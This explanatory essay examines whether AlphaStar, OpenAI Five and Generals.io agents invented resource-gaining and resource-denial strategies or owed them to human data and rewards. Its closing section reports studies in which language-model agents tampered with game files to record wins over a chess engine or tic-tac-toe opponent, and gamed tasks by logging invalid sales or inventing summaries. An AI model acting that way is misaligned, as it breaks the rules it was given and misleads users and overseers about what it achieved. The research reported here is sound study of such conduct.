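AlphaStar, a program DeepMind built to play the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, started with nearly a million human games to copy, while the hide-and-seek agents had none. By late 2019 it was stronger than almost everyone who plays the game online. Some of its play resembled the hiders', because it built a larger economy than people usually do and gave up some of its own forces to damage the opponent's. But people have played StarCraft competitively since the original came out in 1998, so it is much harder to tell whether AlphaStar discovered a strategy or picked it up from them.

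### How the game works

Two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to make buildings, fighting units and more workers. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout to find out what the other side is building. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game. A typical game takes about ten minutes. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies.

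Spending on workers early in the game brings in more resources later but leaves less for defence in the meantime. An opponent's workers are therefore a tempting target. Killing them leaves the opponent with less to spend from then on, although it destroys no buildings and the attacker doesn't get the resources they would have gathered. Human players often use this tactic, which they call harassment.

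### Imitation, reward and a league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training the final version of AlphaStar, starting with 971,000 replays (recordings of human games) from the top 22 per cent of players. At each step of a replay, the policy assigned a probability to every possible action, and training raised the probability of the action the human player took. The researchers then trained it on 16,000 wins by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, the policy already played better than 84 per cent of ranked players.

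The researchers also extracted a summary of the player's strategy from each replay. It listed the first 20 buildings and units in order (the build order), and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The policy usually received this summary as an extra input, so it learned to follow the strategy the summary described.

In the second stage, the agents played each other and learned from reward. They got +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, all at the end of the game. There was no discount, so a slow win was worth as much as a quick one. Two other terms kept the agents close to human play:

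- The agents paid a penalty whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the imitated policy. The penalty is zero if the two policies agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart.
- In some games, the main agents received a strategy summary from a randomly chosen human replay and earned extra reward for following it. The closer their build order and their choice of units came to the human player's, the more they earned. Each type of extra reward was switched on a quarter of the time.

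In AlphaStar's form of self-play, called league training, agents train against a growing pool of past agents and specialised opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used three kinds of agent, which differ mainly in the opponents they face.

Main agents are meant to beat everyone. They played 35 per cent of their games against the latest main agents and 50 per cent against past members of the league, with a preference for the ones they found hardest. If w is the share of games an agent wins against some past opponent, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to

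(1 − w)ᵖ

where p sets how strong the preference is. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats nine times out of ten. The remaining 15 per cent of games were against opponents the agent had forgotten how to beat and against past exploiters.

Main exploiters train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters look for strategies that no other agent in the league can beat. Neither kind has to be good all round, because even one strategy that always works forces the main agents to learn to counter it.

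The league regularly saved frozen copies of all these agents as new opponents. After the league copied a main exploiter, that agent restarted its search for new tricks from the policy trained to imitate human play. League exploiters did the same a quarter of the time.

The researchers trained three main agents (one for each race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The main agents then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, without a build order to follow. The agents reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the game's highest tier, with all three races.

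### Extra workers and sacrificed Oracles

The clearest descriptions of AlphaStar's strategies cover an earlier version that played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes how the strategies changed over 14 days in the league.

At first, agents favoured quick, risky attacks. Some built Photon Cannons, which are defensive turrets, next to the enemy's base, and others used Dark Templars, which are invisible to an unprepared opponent. These attacks became less common as training went on. Later agents built more workers than usual at a base, or sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers.

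The rushes are mostly an attempt to win before the economy matters, so they don't usefully count as gaining resources or denying them. Their decline looks like an autocurriculum, since a surprise attack stops working once opponents have learned to expect it.

Building extra workers is resource gain, although part of the benefit may be defensive. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, noted that human players usually stop adding workers before a base reaches its full mining capacity, because each new worker adds less than the last. AlphaStar kept adding them, even when this delayed its second base. Irpan pointed out that the surplus also protects against harassment, since a player with extra workers can lose a few and still mine well. If that is why the habit helped, it was partly a response to other agents' resource denial, much as hiders locked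 ramps in response to seekers who could climb.

The Oracle attack is resource denial. AlphaStar gave up two expensive units and gained no resources in return, which can still be worthwhile in a zero-sum game if the opponent loses more. The hiders in hide-and-seek used only some of their preparation time to deny seekers the ramps, whereas AlphaStar lost units that could have fought later.

The reward for an attack like this comes much later, at the end of the game, and the attacker may never see how much damage it did. Vinyals and colleagues dealt with this much as OpenAI had, by giving the critic more information than the agent during training, in AlphaStar's case the opponent's observations. Against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained with this information won 82 per cent of their games on average, compared with 22 per cent without it. A plausible explanation is that the critic can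 raise its forecast as soon as the opponent's workers die.

By DeepMind's account, the training did not reward agents for killing workers, so the Oracle attack meets the definition of an instrumental strategy. Building the Oracles is a less certain case, because DeepMind gave some agents in the January league additional objectives, such as building more of a particular unit. After the matches, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, gave the example of an agent that received a reward of 1 for a win, but 2 if it had also built at least one Disruptor, a unit that fires slow, powerful explosives. That agent had a direct incentive to build Disruptors. The agents that sacrificed Oracles may or may not have had a similar incentive to build them, but it would not explain why they sacrificed them to attack the opponent's workers.

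### How far AlphaStar got without human games

People often call strategies like these emergent. The word fits the Oracle attack if it only means that nobody rewarded the attack directly. It is more misleading if readers take it to mean that the strategies arose from self-play alone.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with different amounts of human data to test how much it contributed. They rated the agents on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0.

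| What the agent got from human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no learning from reward | 936 |
| Imitation as a starting point for learning from reward | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategy summaries and rewards for following them | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without human data did worse than the easiest opponent that comes with the game, which scored 418 on the same scale. The strongest agent in the table was rated almost 1,400 points higher than the agent without human data and would win nearly every game against it. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the training raised the rating only from 1,540 to 1,824, so the league mattered much less than the human games.

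Learning from reward still contributed a lot. The best agent in the table is about 600 points stronger than one trained only by imitation, but most of that gain depended on continued guidance from human play. Agents that started from the imitated policy and then learned without that guidance improved by only 84 points.

One reason is that a new strategy often makes an agent worse before it makes it better. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose more often, so training discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and fly them competently in the same game, which takes a precise series of choices over thousands of steps, each with about 10²⁶ possible actions. Training on human replays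 solves this problem because the agent learns roughly how to use every unit before it starts learning from reward.

The comparison is limited because each of these agents trained for at most 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of what an agent in the full league received, and the tests covered only one map and Protoss against Protoss. The opponents used for the ratings had themselves learned from human games, so the ratings favour agents that can handle human-like play. An agent without human data might have done better with more training. David Silver, another leader of the project, said after the January matches that an early version had learned basic strategies entirely through self-play and beaten the game's built-in opponents with them. But DeepMind wrote in its October 2019 *AlphaStar* post that there was "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge,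 even with a strong league.

These ratings also measure only how well the agents play, not which strategies they use, so we cannot infer from them whether the Oracle attack would have appeared without human games. Finding out would require training an agent from scratch until it played well enough for such an attack to matter, and then observing what it does.

### Choosing a known strategy or inventing one

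After learning to imitate human replays, AlphaStar's policy was a mixture of many human styles. Learning from reward could then make a strategy from the replays more common because it won more often (selection), push a known strategy further than people do (refinement), or produce a strategy that no player in the replays had used (invention).

Suppose one player in a thousand sends Oracles to attack workers. A policy trained to imitate human replays will occasionally do the same. If the agent tends to win those games, reinforcement learning makes the attack more common, and after a few days it may be a regular part of the agent's play. A spectator who has rarely seen the attack would think the agent had invented it. To check, one could search the human replays for similar attacks and measure how often the policy made them before reinforcement learning began.

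Most of the strategies in DeepMind's account look like selection or refinement. Players already had a word, "cheese", for tricks like rushes with Photon Cannons and Dark Templars, and harassing workers is also standard. Irpan concluded that none of AlphaStar's strategies seemed entirely new, but that it had taken them further than people had. Building extra workers was one refinement, since people had built large numbers of workers before but had usually stopped sooner. Another was AlphaStar's use of large groups of Stalkers, basic Protoss units that can teleport short distances. Irpan thought this strategy might only work with superhuman control of the units, which the January version sometimes had.

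In its January post, DeepMind reported that some agents discovered drastically new strategies, with new build orders and unit combinations. The comparison was with earlier agents in the league, so these strategies could still have appeared in the human replays.

The professionals' comments support both views. TLO said AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", but also that it had shown him strategies he had not thought of. In January, MaNa was impressed by its "very human style of gameplay". In October, he said the final version had developed its own strategies, different from those of human players. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a third professional, thought its strategies and style were entirely its own and wondered how much of the game professionals had really explored.

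These comments are worth taking seriously because professionals know the usual strategies very well. But DeepMind chose the quotations for its own announcements, TLO was a co-author of the paper, and the other two had advised the team. Professionals are also more likely to know that a strategy is rare at the top level than to know whether weaker players in the replays had tried it.

The AI researcher Vanessa Volz argued in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* that the professionals had trouble reacting to AlphaStar's overproduction of some units because they were not used to it. There is also a little evidence that the extra workers were useful in themselves. MaNa tried the same approach in a later exhibition game against another version of AlphaStar, won, and thought it had worked well. But that was only one game, against a version that had trained for just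 seven days.

### Later work with more and less human data

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar with far less computing power. They trained agents to play Zerg against Zerg, starting with about 310,000 human replays. When they copied AlphaStar's league, the agents kept getting stronger, but within five days their strategies had very little variety.

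Han and colleagues restored the variety by adding more human knowledge. They trained six versions of the imitated policy on replays that featured particular units or strategies, such as attacking with workers at the start of the game. New exploiters started from these versions. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as what to build after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained the agents to follow them. Without the rules, the agents failed to explore many important strategies. The finished agent beat two Master league players, one 5–0 and the other 4–1.

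This suggests that league training works better for selecting strategies than for producing them, at least on a small budget. AlphaStar's exploiters trained for much longer between resets and faced all three races, so they may have found more strategies on their own.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later Google DeepMind project, used no self-play. Its agents learned only from recorded human games, using both simple imitation and methods that take account of rewards. The best agent won 90 per cent of games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. The agents could not try out new strategies during training, so they must have improved by making better use of the replays. A large improvement in play is therefore not good evidence that an agent has invented new strategies.

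Programs can now also beat StarCraft II's built-in opponents without anyone supplying replays. When DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, opened the game to researchers, *StarCraft II* (2017) reported that standard learning agents could not beat even the easiest of these opponents in the full game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI coding agents a description of the game, access to its controls and an empty file, and let them write and test a program that plays by itself. In three attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat.

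Astra is a language model trained on large amounts of text, which very likely included advice on how to play StarCraft. So although it was given no human games to imitate, its programs do not show what an agent would come up with on its own. They are closer to *AgentGarten*'s hide-and-seek players, which started with knowledge of what a ramp is for.

Generals.io, a simpler strategy game, provides a better test. Two players move armies across a mostly hidden grid, and the first to capture the other's base, called the general, wins. Every 50 turns, each ordinary square a player owns produces one soldier. Players can also capture castles, which produce soldiers continuously, but they lose 40 to 50 soldiers in taking one. A player who takes a square from the opponent just before the 50-turn mark gains a soldier the opponent would have received, so the same move both gains resources and denies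 them to the opponent.

Straka and Schmid's agent, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), did this. It turned small leads into large ones by timing its attacks on enemy land to come just before new soldiers appeared. But it had learned from expert replays and received shaped rewards, so the same question applies to it as to AlphaStar. When Straka and Schmid trained it without the shaped rewards, it became too aggressive and easy to exploit. Vinyals described a similar problem in StarCraft, where imitation had so far been the only way to keep agents from settling on early all-out attacks.

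A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) showed in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that neither the replays nor the shaped rewards were necessary. Their agent started with a random policy, was rewarded only with +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and played only against its current self, without a league. Random moves almost never capture a distant general, so they helped the agent by placing the two generals only two to six squares apart in the first games and increasing the distance as it improved.

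After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent was the strongest player on the game's public ranking. It came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test and beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. Straka and colleagues focus on how well it plays and do not list its tactics. However, a general produces only one soldier every other turn, and all further growth comes from land and castles, so an agent could hardly win this often without taking territory. It must have learned to take territory without being shown or directly rewarded for it.

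Shaped rewards still helped early on. In a smaller experiment, agents with them were 150 rating points ahead after a day, but only 90 points ahead after two. The researchers expect the gap to keep shrinking with more training. If so, the earlier agent's excessive aggression may have resulted from too little training, and so could some of the early rushes in StarCraft.

But Generals.io is much smaller than StarCraft II. On the largest board, an agent chooses among fewer than 5,000 moves each turn, compared with about 10²⁶ actions in StarCraft II, and it does not have to learn to use dozens of different units. Success in Generals.io shows that self-play can teach an agent to acquire resources without human examples, but AlphaStar may still have needed them. OpenAI Five is a closer comparison because it learned Dota 2, a far more complex game than Generals.io, with almost no human data, although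 its designers rewarded it for much more than winning.

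## Dota 2: rewarded and unrewarded strategies in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a team of five software players for the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Unlike AlphaStar, it did not start by imitating human games. Its training rewarded winning, as well as gold, experience, destroyed towers and more than a dozen other results that good players value. To judge whether one of its strategies was instrumental, we have to check how much of that strategy was directly rewarded.

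### How the game works

Two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. A game usually takes about 45 minutes. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps keep walking down the lanes to attack the other side.

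Heroes get stronger by gaining experience and by buying equipment with gold. Much of the gold comes from killing enemy creeps, but a hero has to land the killing blow, known as the last hit, to get it. Players can also kill their own weakened creeps so that no enemy gets the last hit. This is called denying, and it is an ordinary form of resource denial in Dota 2 that even beginners hear about.

### Ten months of self-play

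*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the agents. A separate copy of the same network controls each hero. Each copy has its own memory and receives an input that identifies its hero. The network started with random weights. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games, but consistently used basic human strategies after several days of training.

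The agents played 80 per cent of their games against the latest version of themselves and 20 per cent against past versions. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the chance of drawing it was proportional to e to the power qᵢ. Whenever the current agents beat that version, its score fell by

η / (N pᵢ)

where η is 0.01, N is the number of past versions and pᵢ is the chance of drawing this one. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that some versions play less often, so how fast a score falls depends on how often that version loses when it does play. Old versions that no longer put up a fight gradually drop out, and the ones that still win remain.

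Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019, with some interruptions, and amounted to about 45,000 years of play by the championship match, according to OpenAI (2019). In August 2018, the agents lost to two professional teams. Eight months later they beat OG, the world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against the agents for four days, and the agents won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. The win rate is still about 99 per cent without the 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, often because it was losing. The agents could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed a few items that let a player control several units at once.

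Hand-written scripts bought each hero's items and improved its abilities in a fixed order. They also chose which items the hero kept ready for use and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. So the agents learned to collect gold but had little control over what the scripts bought with it.

During training, OpenAI randomly varied the shopping lists, partly by adding items that people often buy for the same hero. Berner and colleagues write that this step is the only part of the system that relies on data from human games. OpenAI had considered using much more of this data. Its *More on Dota 2* (2017) mentions 5.8 million expert games and calls imitation a good place to start, but OpenAI Five did not use imitation. Human knowledge of the game entered the system mainly through the reward, but also through the scripts.

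### Rewards for gold and for keeping it from the enemy

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function at the start of the project, based on what the team knew about Dota 2, and changed it little after that. It covers about twenty kinds of event, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero that gains it |
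| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero that gains it |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | The hero that kills it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |

A hero that collects about 830 gold at the very start of a game earns as much reward for it as for winning. Killing an enemy hero brings in so much gold and experience that the designers gave the kill itself a reward of −0.6 to reduce the total.

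Three adjustments follow. The first shares rewards within the team. If ρ is what a hero earned and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ, which OpenAI calls team spirit, is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, each hero keeps what it earns, and at 1 all five share equally. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, because agents learn the basics of fighting more easily when they are rewarded for their own actions.

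When τ is 1, every hero on the team loses 0.2 points when any one of them dies, so a hero has no more reason to protect itself than to protect a teammate. This can make a hero look selfless. In an exhibition game with mixed teams of people and agents, the presenter Jorien "Sheever" van der Heijden said that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point".

The second adjustment subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. OpenAI did this to keep the two teams from finding arrangements that benefit both, such as collecting gold in separate parts of the map and leaving each other alone. The adjustment also rewards resource denial. If a team keeps one enemy hero from collecting 500 gold, that hero misses out on 500 × 0.006 = 3.0 points. The average for the five enemies falls by 0.6, so each hero on the denying team gains 0.6. When τ is 1, each would also gain 0.6 if one hero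 on their team collected 500 gold, so gaining gold and denying it are rewarded equally.

Finally, every reward except the one for winning or losing shrinks to 60% of its value every ten minutes. Heroes earn far more late in the game, so without this correction, learning would concentrate on the final stages. The 0.6 points in the example shrink to 0.36 after ten minutes and 0.13 after thirty.

One of the first things OpenAI Five's agents learned was to try to steal Bounty runes, which give gold to whoever collects them, from their opponents. The agents earned points both for the gold they took and for the gold their opponents lost, so their pursuit of gold, and their efforts to keep it from the enemy, are weak evidence of instrumental strategies. If they had earned points only for winning, stealing the runes would be a good example of agents learning to acquire resources.

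Early in training, the agents preferred large group fights to building up resources, even though gold was rewarded from the start. Berner and colleagues report that this strategy often won games in under 20 minutes but left the agents no way to recover when it failed. Later versions avoided fights when they were behind and collected gold instead.

### Strategies without a reward of their own

Creep blocking offers the clearest comparison. At the start of a game, players can walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the two sides' creeps meet closer to the player's own tower, where it is safer to collect last hits. OpenAI's 2017 one-against-one agent learned this in separate training with a special reward for it. The following year, a team member left a two-against-two model training while on vacation, and it learned to block creeps without any special guidance or reward.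 The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also reports that the newer agents learned to do this on their own.

Creep blocking was therefore an instrumental strategy for the two-against-two model, though it may have been easy to learn. If that model's reward resembled OpenAI Five's, a hero that blocked well would have earned extra points for gold soon afterwards, rather than only at the end of the game. The result also came from a single run and was unexpected.

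The one-against-one agent also learned in self-play to bait its opponents into attacking too eagerly. After some extra training in August 2017, it began to lose a lot of health in the first minutes of a game, and the team considered going back to the earlier version before noticing the baiting. The agent earned points for health as well as for winning, so it was sacrificing health, which was directly rewarded, for a later advantage. With more self-play, it learned to counter the bait, much as hiders had learned to counter ramps.

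The agent had also learned to cast its spells from where the enemy could not see it. The professional player Sumail pointed this out to the developers, who had not known why it was useful. A hero carrying a magic wand item can store energy when an enemy it can see casts a spell, and later use it to heal. By casting out of sight, the agent kept its opponent from storing that energy. The developers did not know about this rule, so they cannot have rewarded this form of resource denial on purpose.

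OpenAI Five's strategies are larger and harder to separate from the reward. Each team has a safe lane, where the creeps meet closer to its own towers, and usually sends the hero that most needs gold to that lane. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to take control of the enemy's, which forced the fight onto the side that was harder for the enemy to defend. Professional teams had adopted this approach only a few years earlier. The commentator and former professional William "Blitz" Lee said he had played for eight years before he learned it, and only because another team told him.

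OpenAI Five did not learn to trade lanes from human games, and it earned no points for abandoning a lane. But it did earn points for the gold its opponents missed and the towers it destroyed, so the benefits of the trade were largely rewarded. Discovering that the trade was worth making was still an achievement, but it is different from learning to take a lane purely because it helps to win.

Giving early gold to support heroes is a more doubtful case. Human teams usually leave most of the gold to a few heroes that become very powerful later, and the supports help them get it. In June 2018, OpenAI noticed that its agents gave supports much more gold and experience than people do, which let the team do more damage early and press its advantage. This may have been a good strategy, but the reward function could also explain it. A unit of gold earned every hero the same reward, which was highest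 at the start of the game. While team spirit was low, a support that left gold to a teammate also gave up most of the reward for it. Later in training, the agents began to concentrate gold in their strongest heroes, as people do. This is consistent with the rise in team spirit, but the researchers did not test the connection.

The reward function may also have encouraged the agents to spend freely, since heroes earned points for gaining gold but lost none for spending it. In the first game against OG, the agents surprised spectators by paying to revive dead heroes immediately, a move called a buyback. Player.One (2019) credits this move with turning the game around, and Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* lists early revivals among the unconventional methods that helped the agents win. Human players tend to save their gold for a buyback later in the game, when missing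 a fight can lose them the match. Berner and colleagues also found that OpenAI Five used up resources and powerful abilities more readily than people, who prefer to keep them for a better opportunity.

Some of the agents' style came from the rules. In the version OpenAI showed in early August 2018, each hero had its own courier, which enemies could not kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers kept bringing healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. This produced the constant pressure the agents were known for. OpenAI replaced the extra couriers with the usual single courier a few days before the agents played the professionals. As with the building material in hide-and-seek, the designers had made a strategy unusually attractive without rewarding it.

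### Training with a reward only for winning

To test how much the agents depended on the extra rewards, OpenAI trained some of them with a reward only for winning or losing. This was the closest the project came to testing how agents would play without the rewards for gold and denial.

In the one-against-one game, an agent trained without the extra rewards reached about the level of a semi-professional, with a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a system based on the results of games between agents. The best agent trained with the extra rewards reached 90. The agent without them learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while in the middle of training.

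In the full game, the agents reached a rating of 155, which is not comparable with the 70 because the two versions of the game use different opponents for their ratings. A hand-written program that can beat beginners is rated around 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG is rated 254. A lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80 per cent of games, so the agents, which are about 50 points ahead of the program, should beat it almost every time.

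For this run, Berner and colleagues extended the period over which future rewards count from about three minutes to an hour. With the usual setting, a win half an hour away would have counted for less than 0.01% of its full value, so the agents would have had almost nothing to learn from until a game was nearly over.

The researchers concluded from watching the games that these agents played less effectively early in the game but had learned to coordinate their fights late in the game. Coordinated fighting therefore does not depend on rewards for gold, kills or towers. It makes sense that they learned the late game first, because an action shortly before the end has a clear connection to the result, while the value of an extra last hit in the second minute is hard to separate from the effects of thousands of later decisions.

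The evidence on resources is weaker. Much of the competition over creeps happens at the beginning of the game, when these agents played worst. They may have collected gold deliberately, but heroes in Dota 2 also receive some gold just for being in the game, and more as a by-product of fighting their way to the enemy base. Berner and colleagues do not report how often the agents denied creeps or kept opponents away from them. A count of denied creeps per game, with and without the extra rewards, would have been more informative than the ratings.

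The run was also small and short compared with OpenAI Five's ten-month run, so these agents might have learned to compete for gold with more training. The Generals.io agent rewarded only for winning learned to take territory, but it started with easier games, which OpenAI did not provide for its Dota agents.

### Signs of planning

OpenAI looked for signs of planning by training small additional networks to predict later events in the game from the agents' internal state, the memory that each hero's network carries from one step to the next.

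Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, describe the method. For an event such as a hero destroying a tower, the network learns to output a number that is 1 just before the event and smaller the further away it is:

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The agents take 7.5 steps a second, so an event a minute away gives a value of about 0.6. If the event isn't going to happen, the value should be close to 0.

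Training used only 34-second pieces of games, and most attacks on a tower lie outside any given piece. When a piece ended without the event, the researchers used the small network's final prediction as the target for the earlier steps. The critic in reinforcement learning passes information back from later in the game in much the same way.

Raiman and colleagues tested the predictions on 1,000 self-play games and could often use them to identify an attack on a building 30 to 90 seconds in advance. Predictions about the agents' own attacks were best at about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions about enemy attacks kept improving until the last version, 56,000.

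In the first game against OG, the small networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the agents were about to destroy them. In the second, they predicted that the agents would go on to attack a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

Predictions could also differ between heroes. Berner and colleagues describe cases in which the networks predicted that most of the team would join an attack but one or two heroes would not, and those one or two turned out to be busy elsewhere. In another case, the predicted probability that two heroes would destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell back to zero when enemies chased them away. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.

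A separate output of the network estimated the chance of winning. OpenAI (2018), in its August account of a match against strong human players, describes choosing heroes by comparing these estimates for every possible pair of teams. OpenAI Five's estimated chance was 95 per cent in the first game and 76 per cent in the second, and the agents won both. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad team for the agents. Their estimated chance fell to 2.9 per cent, and they lost.

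These results show that the agents' internal state contained information about what was likely to happen next, but they are less convincing as evidence of planning. If five heroes are walking towards a weakly defended tower, a good commentator can also predict an attack just from seeing where everyone is. The internal state might contain the same clues without containing a decision to attack. Some of the predictions were about enemy attacks, which cannot have been the agents' own plans.

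Researchers could strengthen the case in two ways. They could train the same small networks on the visible game state alone and check whether they do worse. They could also change the part of the internal state that seems to represent an attack and check whether the heroes go somewhere else. Neither paper reports such a test. Raiman and colleagues do give a reason to expect some form of plan, which is that the memory is one of the few things that could keep a hero's actions consistent over a longer stretch of the game.

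Even if the agents planned these attacks, their aim was to destroy buildings, which earned them points directly. To find evidence that they planned an instrumental strategy, one would have to predict a decision such as giving up a lane, well before the heroes left it.

### Bugs and bad habits

Berner and colleagues do not describe OpenAI Five using any exploit like the seekers' box surfing. Most of the odd behaviour they report made the agents worse.

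At one stage, the agents kept all five heroes together in one lane and fought anyone who came near. This earned more in the short term but left the gold in the other two lanes to the enemy. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to random lanes during training and subtracting 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane. A later experiment without the penalty went about as well, so the penalty may not have been necessary.

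The agents also learned to stay away from Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable item called the Aegis. Taking the Aegis earned every hero 5 points, as much as winning the game. But early in training the agents had no chance against Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it. OpenAI solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes killed it.

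When OpenAI trained the system again from scratch in 2019, the agents' play got worse once they started using the Divine Rapier, a very powerful weapon that a hero drops on dying and an enemy can pick up. Their play improved again when OpenAI banned the item. The first training run had not had this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect this is because team spirit had already reached 1 when they introduced the weapon in that run. With less reward sharing, gaining or losing such a valuable item may have made each hero's rewards too erratic for the critic to predict.

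Heroes often placed wards, which let a team see part of the map, in the direction they were walking. OpenAI suspected that this apparent scouting was a by-product of the network's design, in which a single part chose both where to walk and where to place wards, and was used mostly for walking. OpenAI split that part in two so that the network could learn each choice separately.

The reward function also had mistakes. The version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25. A forum user in jsevillamol's Shortform cites this as possible evidence against the view that small errors in specifying a goal grow into large ones under training, but calls it "hardly conclusive". It is a weak test because heroes reach level 25 only late in a game, and the agents still earned points for many other things that helped them win. OpenAI does not report whether the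 agents tried to avoid level 25.

Another discovery suggests that the agents could win more often without earning more reward. While fixing a different problem, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the new version won about 55 per cent of its games against the old one. Changing the same parameters in other random directions always made the agents worse. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special, but they suggested that training had missed the improvement because it left the agents' total reward about the same.

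## Language-model agents told to win a game

The agents in the earlier cases could act only through their game's controls. OpenAI Five, for example, could move a hero but could not open the computer's record of that hero's health. An agent built on a language model often has that kind of access. Developers train the model to follow instructions and connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The agent may then be able to read and change files on the computer where it is playing the game.

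A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a written instruction. Companies use reinforcement learning in developing these models, but in most of the experiments below, researchers neither trained the model on the task nor rewarded it. For these agents, a strategy is instrumental if it helps carry out the instruction but is not part of it.

### Chess and tic-tac-toe

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a powerful chess engine. The models could enter moves, but they also had general access to the computer running the game, and some altered the stored position instead of playing on. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win this way in 37 per cent of its games and succeeded in only about 6 per cent of all its games. DeepSeek's R1 tried in about 11 per cent of its games.

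Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. A revised version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, a newer reasoning model that also did it often without such a hint.

Altering a stored chess position goes further than the exploits in hide-and-seek because it bypasses the rules of the game. Box-surfing seekers still used only the movements the game gave them. Altering the position helps carry out the instruction to win if "win" means getting the computer to record a win, but not if it means beating the engine at chess.

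The wording of the instruction can make a large difference. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a tic-tac-toe game to three reasoning models. The model played X, in a position that would lose to any competent opponent. The description listed the available actions, including changing the game's files. Each model wrote which action it would take, but was not connected to a real game.

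With no further instruction, all three models always chose a legal move. When Malmqvist added that their aim was to win, only o3-mini chose to alter the game, in 6 per cent of its answers. When he told them to always find a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless, the models chose to alter the game in 63 to 81 per cent of their answers. When he told them never to consider a move that would lead to losing, more than half of their answers were to leave the game. In a position that looks hopeless, "find a creative way to win" is close to a request to break the rules, so the high rates are weak evidence of what models do when nobody encourages them.

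### The same habit outside games

Newer models also satisfy the literal wording of a task at the expense of its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings to measure it. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise an article whose file is empty, and a loose automatic check will accept an invented summary. Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

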